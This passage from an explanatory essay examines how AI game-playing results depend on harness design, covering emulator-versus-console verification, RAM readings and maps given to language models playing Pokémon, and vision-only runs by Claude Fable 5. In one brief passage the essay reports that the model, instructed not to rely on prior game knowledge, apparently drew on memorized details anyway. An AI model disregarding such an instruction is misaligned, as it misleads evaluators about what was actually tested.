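A successful replay is strong evidence that a glitch is real, but a failed one is harder to interpret. In *Console De-Verified*, a discussion on the TASVideos forum, one member says that an NES run usually repeats fairly reliably once it has worked on a console. Another points out that some NES games depend on what RAM contains at power-on. A replay of such a game may fail on a console even if the emulator runs the game's program correctly.

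Failures can also come from a real difference between the emulator and the console. Ukikipedia, a wiki about Super Mario 64, warns that the Nintendo 64 crashes in some situations where the emulator Mupen doesn't. A run can therefore finish in Mupen and crash on the console, so players have verified many important runs on real hardware.

### What the program is allowed to see

A person playing a game sees the screen and hears the sound. A program that reads every enemy's exact position from memory has privileged information, which an ordinary player doesn't get. This makes its results hard to compare with a person's, even if it copes well with random changes.

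It matters whether the program uses the information while searching or while playing. Go-Explore can use savestates and hand-made cells during its search, but its final policy receives only the screen. Many language models that play Pokémon receive readings from memory at every turn through a harness, the software that describes the situation to the model and turns its answers into button presses.

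*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models, describes the harness for Gemini Plays Pokémon. The model received a screenshot of Pokémon Blue overlaid with some information from RAM. The harness also automatically mapped the coordinates of each explored tile and counted the player's visits to it. Changing the Gemini model while keeping the same harness strongly affected progress, so the harness alone doesn't explain the results.

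Developers added these tools because the models were poor at reading the screen. *Research Notes*, a 2025 account of running three models on Pokémon Red, calls their vision of the game "Really Bad", and its author considered adding a separate copy of Claude just to give directions from a map. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to interpret the screen.

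Tests on Pokémon Red in *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for language models, suggest that screenshots added little once a model had a text description of the game's state. GPT-4o scored 38.9 with text alone and 41.7 with text and screenshots, a difference well within the variation between its three attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 either way. These results don't show how the models would have done with screenshots alone.

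In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots. The model had no map, navigation tool or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Anthropic didn't say how many turns or attempts this took.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze tested part of Anthropic's claim with a new harness. On each turn, the model received a screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The blogger did only one run and stopped it after 2,000 turns, so it supports only the first part of the claim.

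Qingze also examined nine publicly available harnesses. Some described as showing the model only the screen also gave it coordinates and a map number from RAM. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way to store notes.

| Run | Information besides the screen | Result |
|---|---|---|
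| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pokémon Red | Text from RAM and a navigation tool | Got near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini, Pokémon Blue | Selected RAM values and a map of explored tiles | Finished the game |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (Anthropic) | No game information | Finished the game |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (qingze) | Its own notes | First badge after 1,785 turns |
| Claude Fable 5, Pokémon Crystal (qingze) | Its own notes | Still on an early route after 763 turns |

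The table shows that a newer model could finish a Pokémon game without memory readings that developers had recently considered necessary. It can't show how much the readings helped, because the models and games differ as well as the tools. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same game with and without the readings.

Memorization may also have helped in the Crystal run. While playing FireRed, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before the game gave it that item. It could only have known the name from its training data, which presumably included guides to the game. Qingze had instructed it not to rely on such knowledge.

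In Crystal, the model identified roughly where to go but failed three times to cross Route 29. Qingze concluded that its success in FireRed depended more on detailed knowledge of the game than on its ability to read the screen. That is plausible, but the Crystal test was only one short session, and the route may simply be harder to cross. Unlike the Brute, Fable 5 could respond when a move failed, so it wasn't replaying a stored sequence, though it had probably memorized the plot and the route.

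Neither removing memory readings nor adding sticky actions removes this kind of knowledge. A better test needs a map that the model hasn't seen in training, so qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, moved the same model and harness to Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game.
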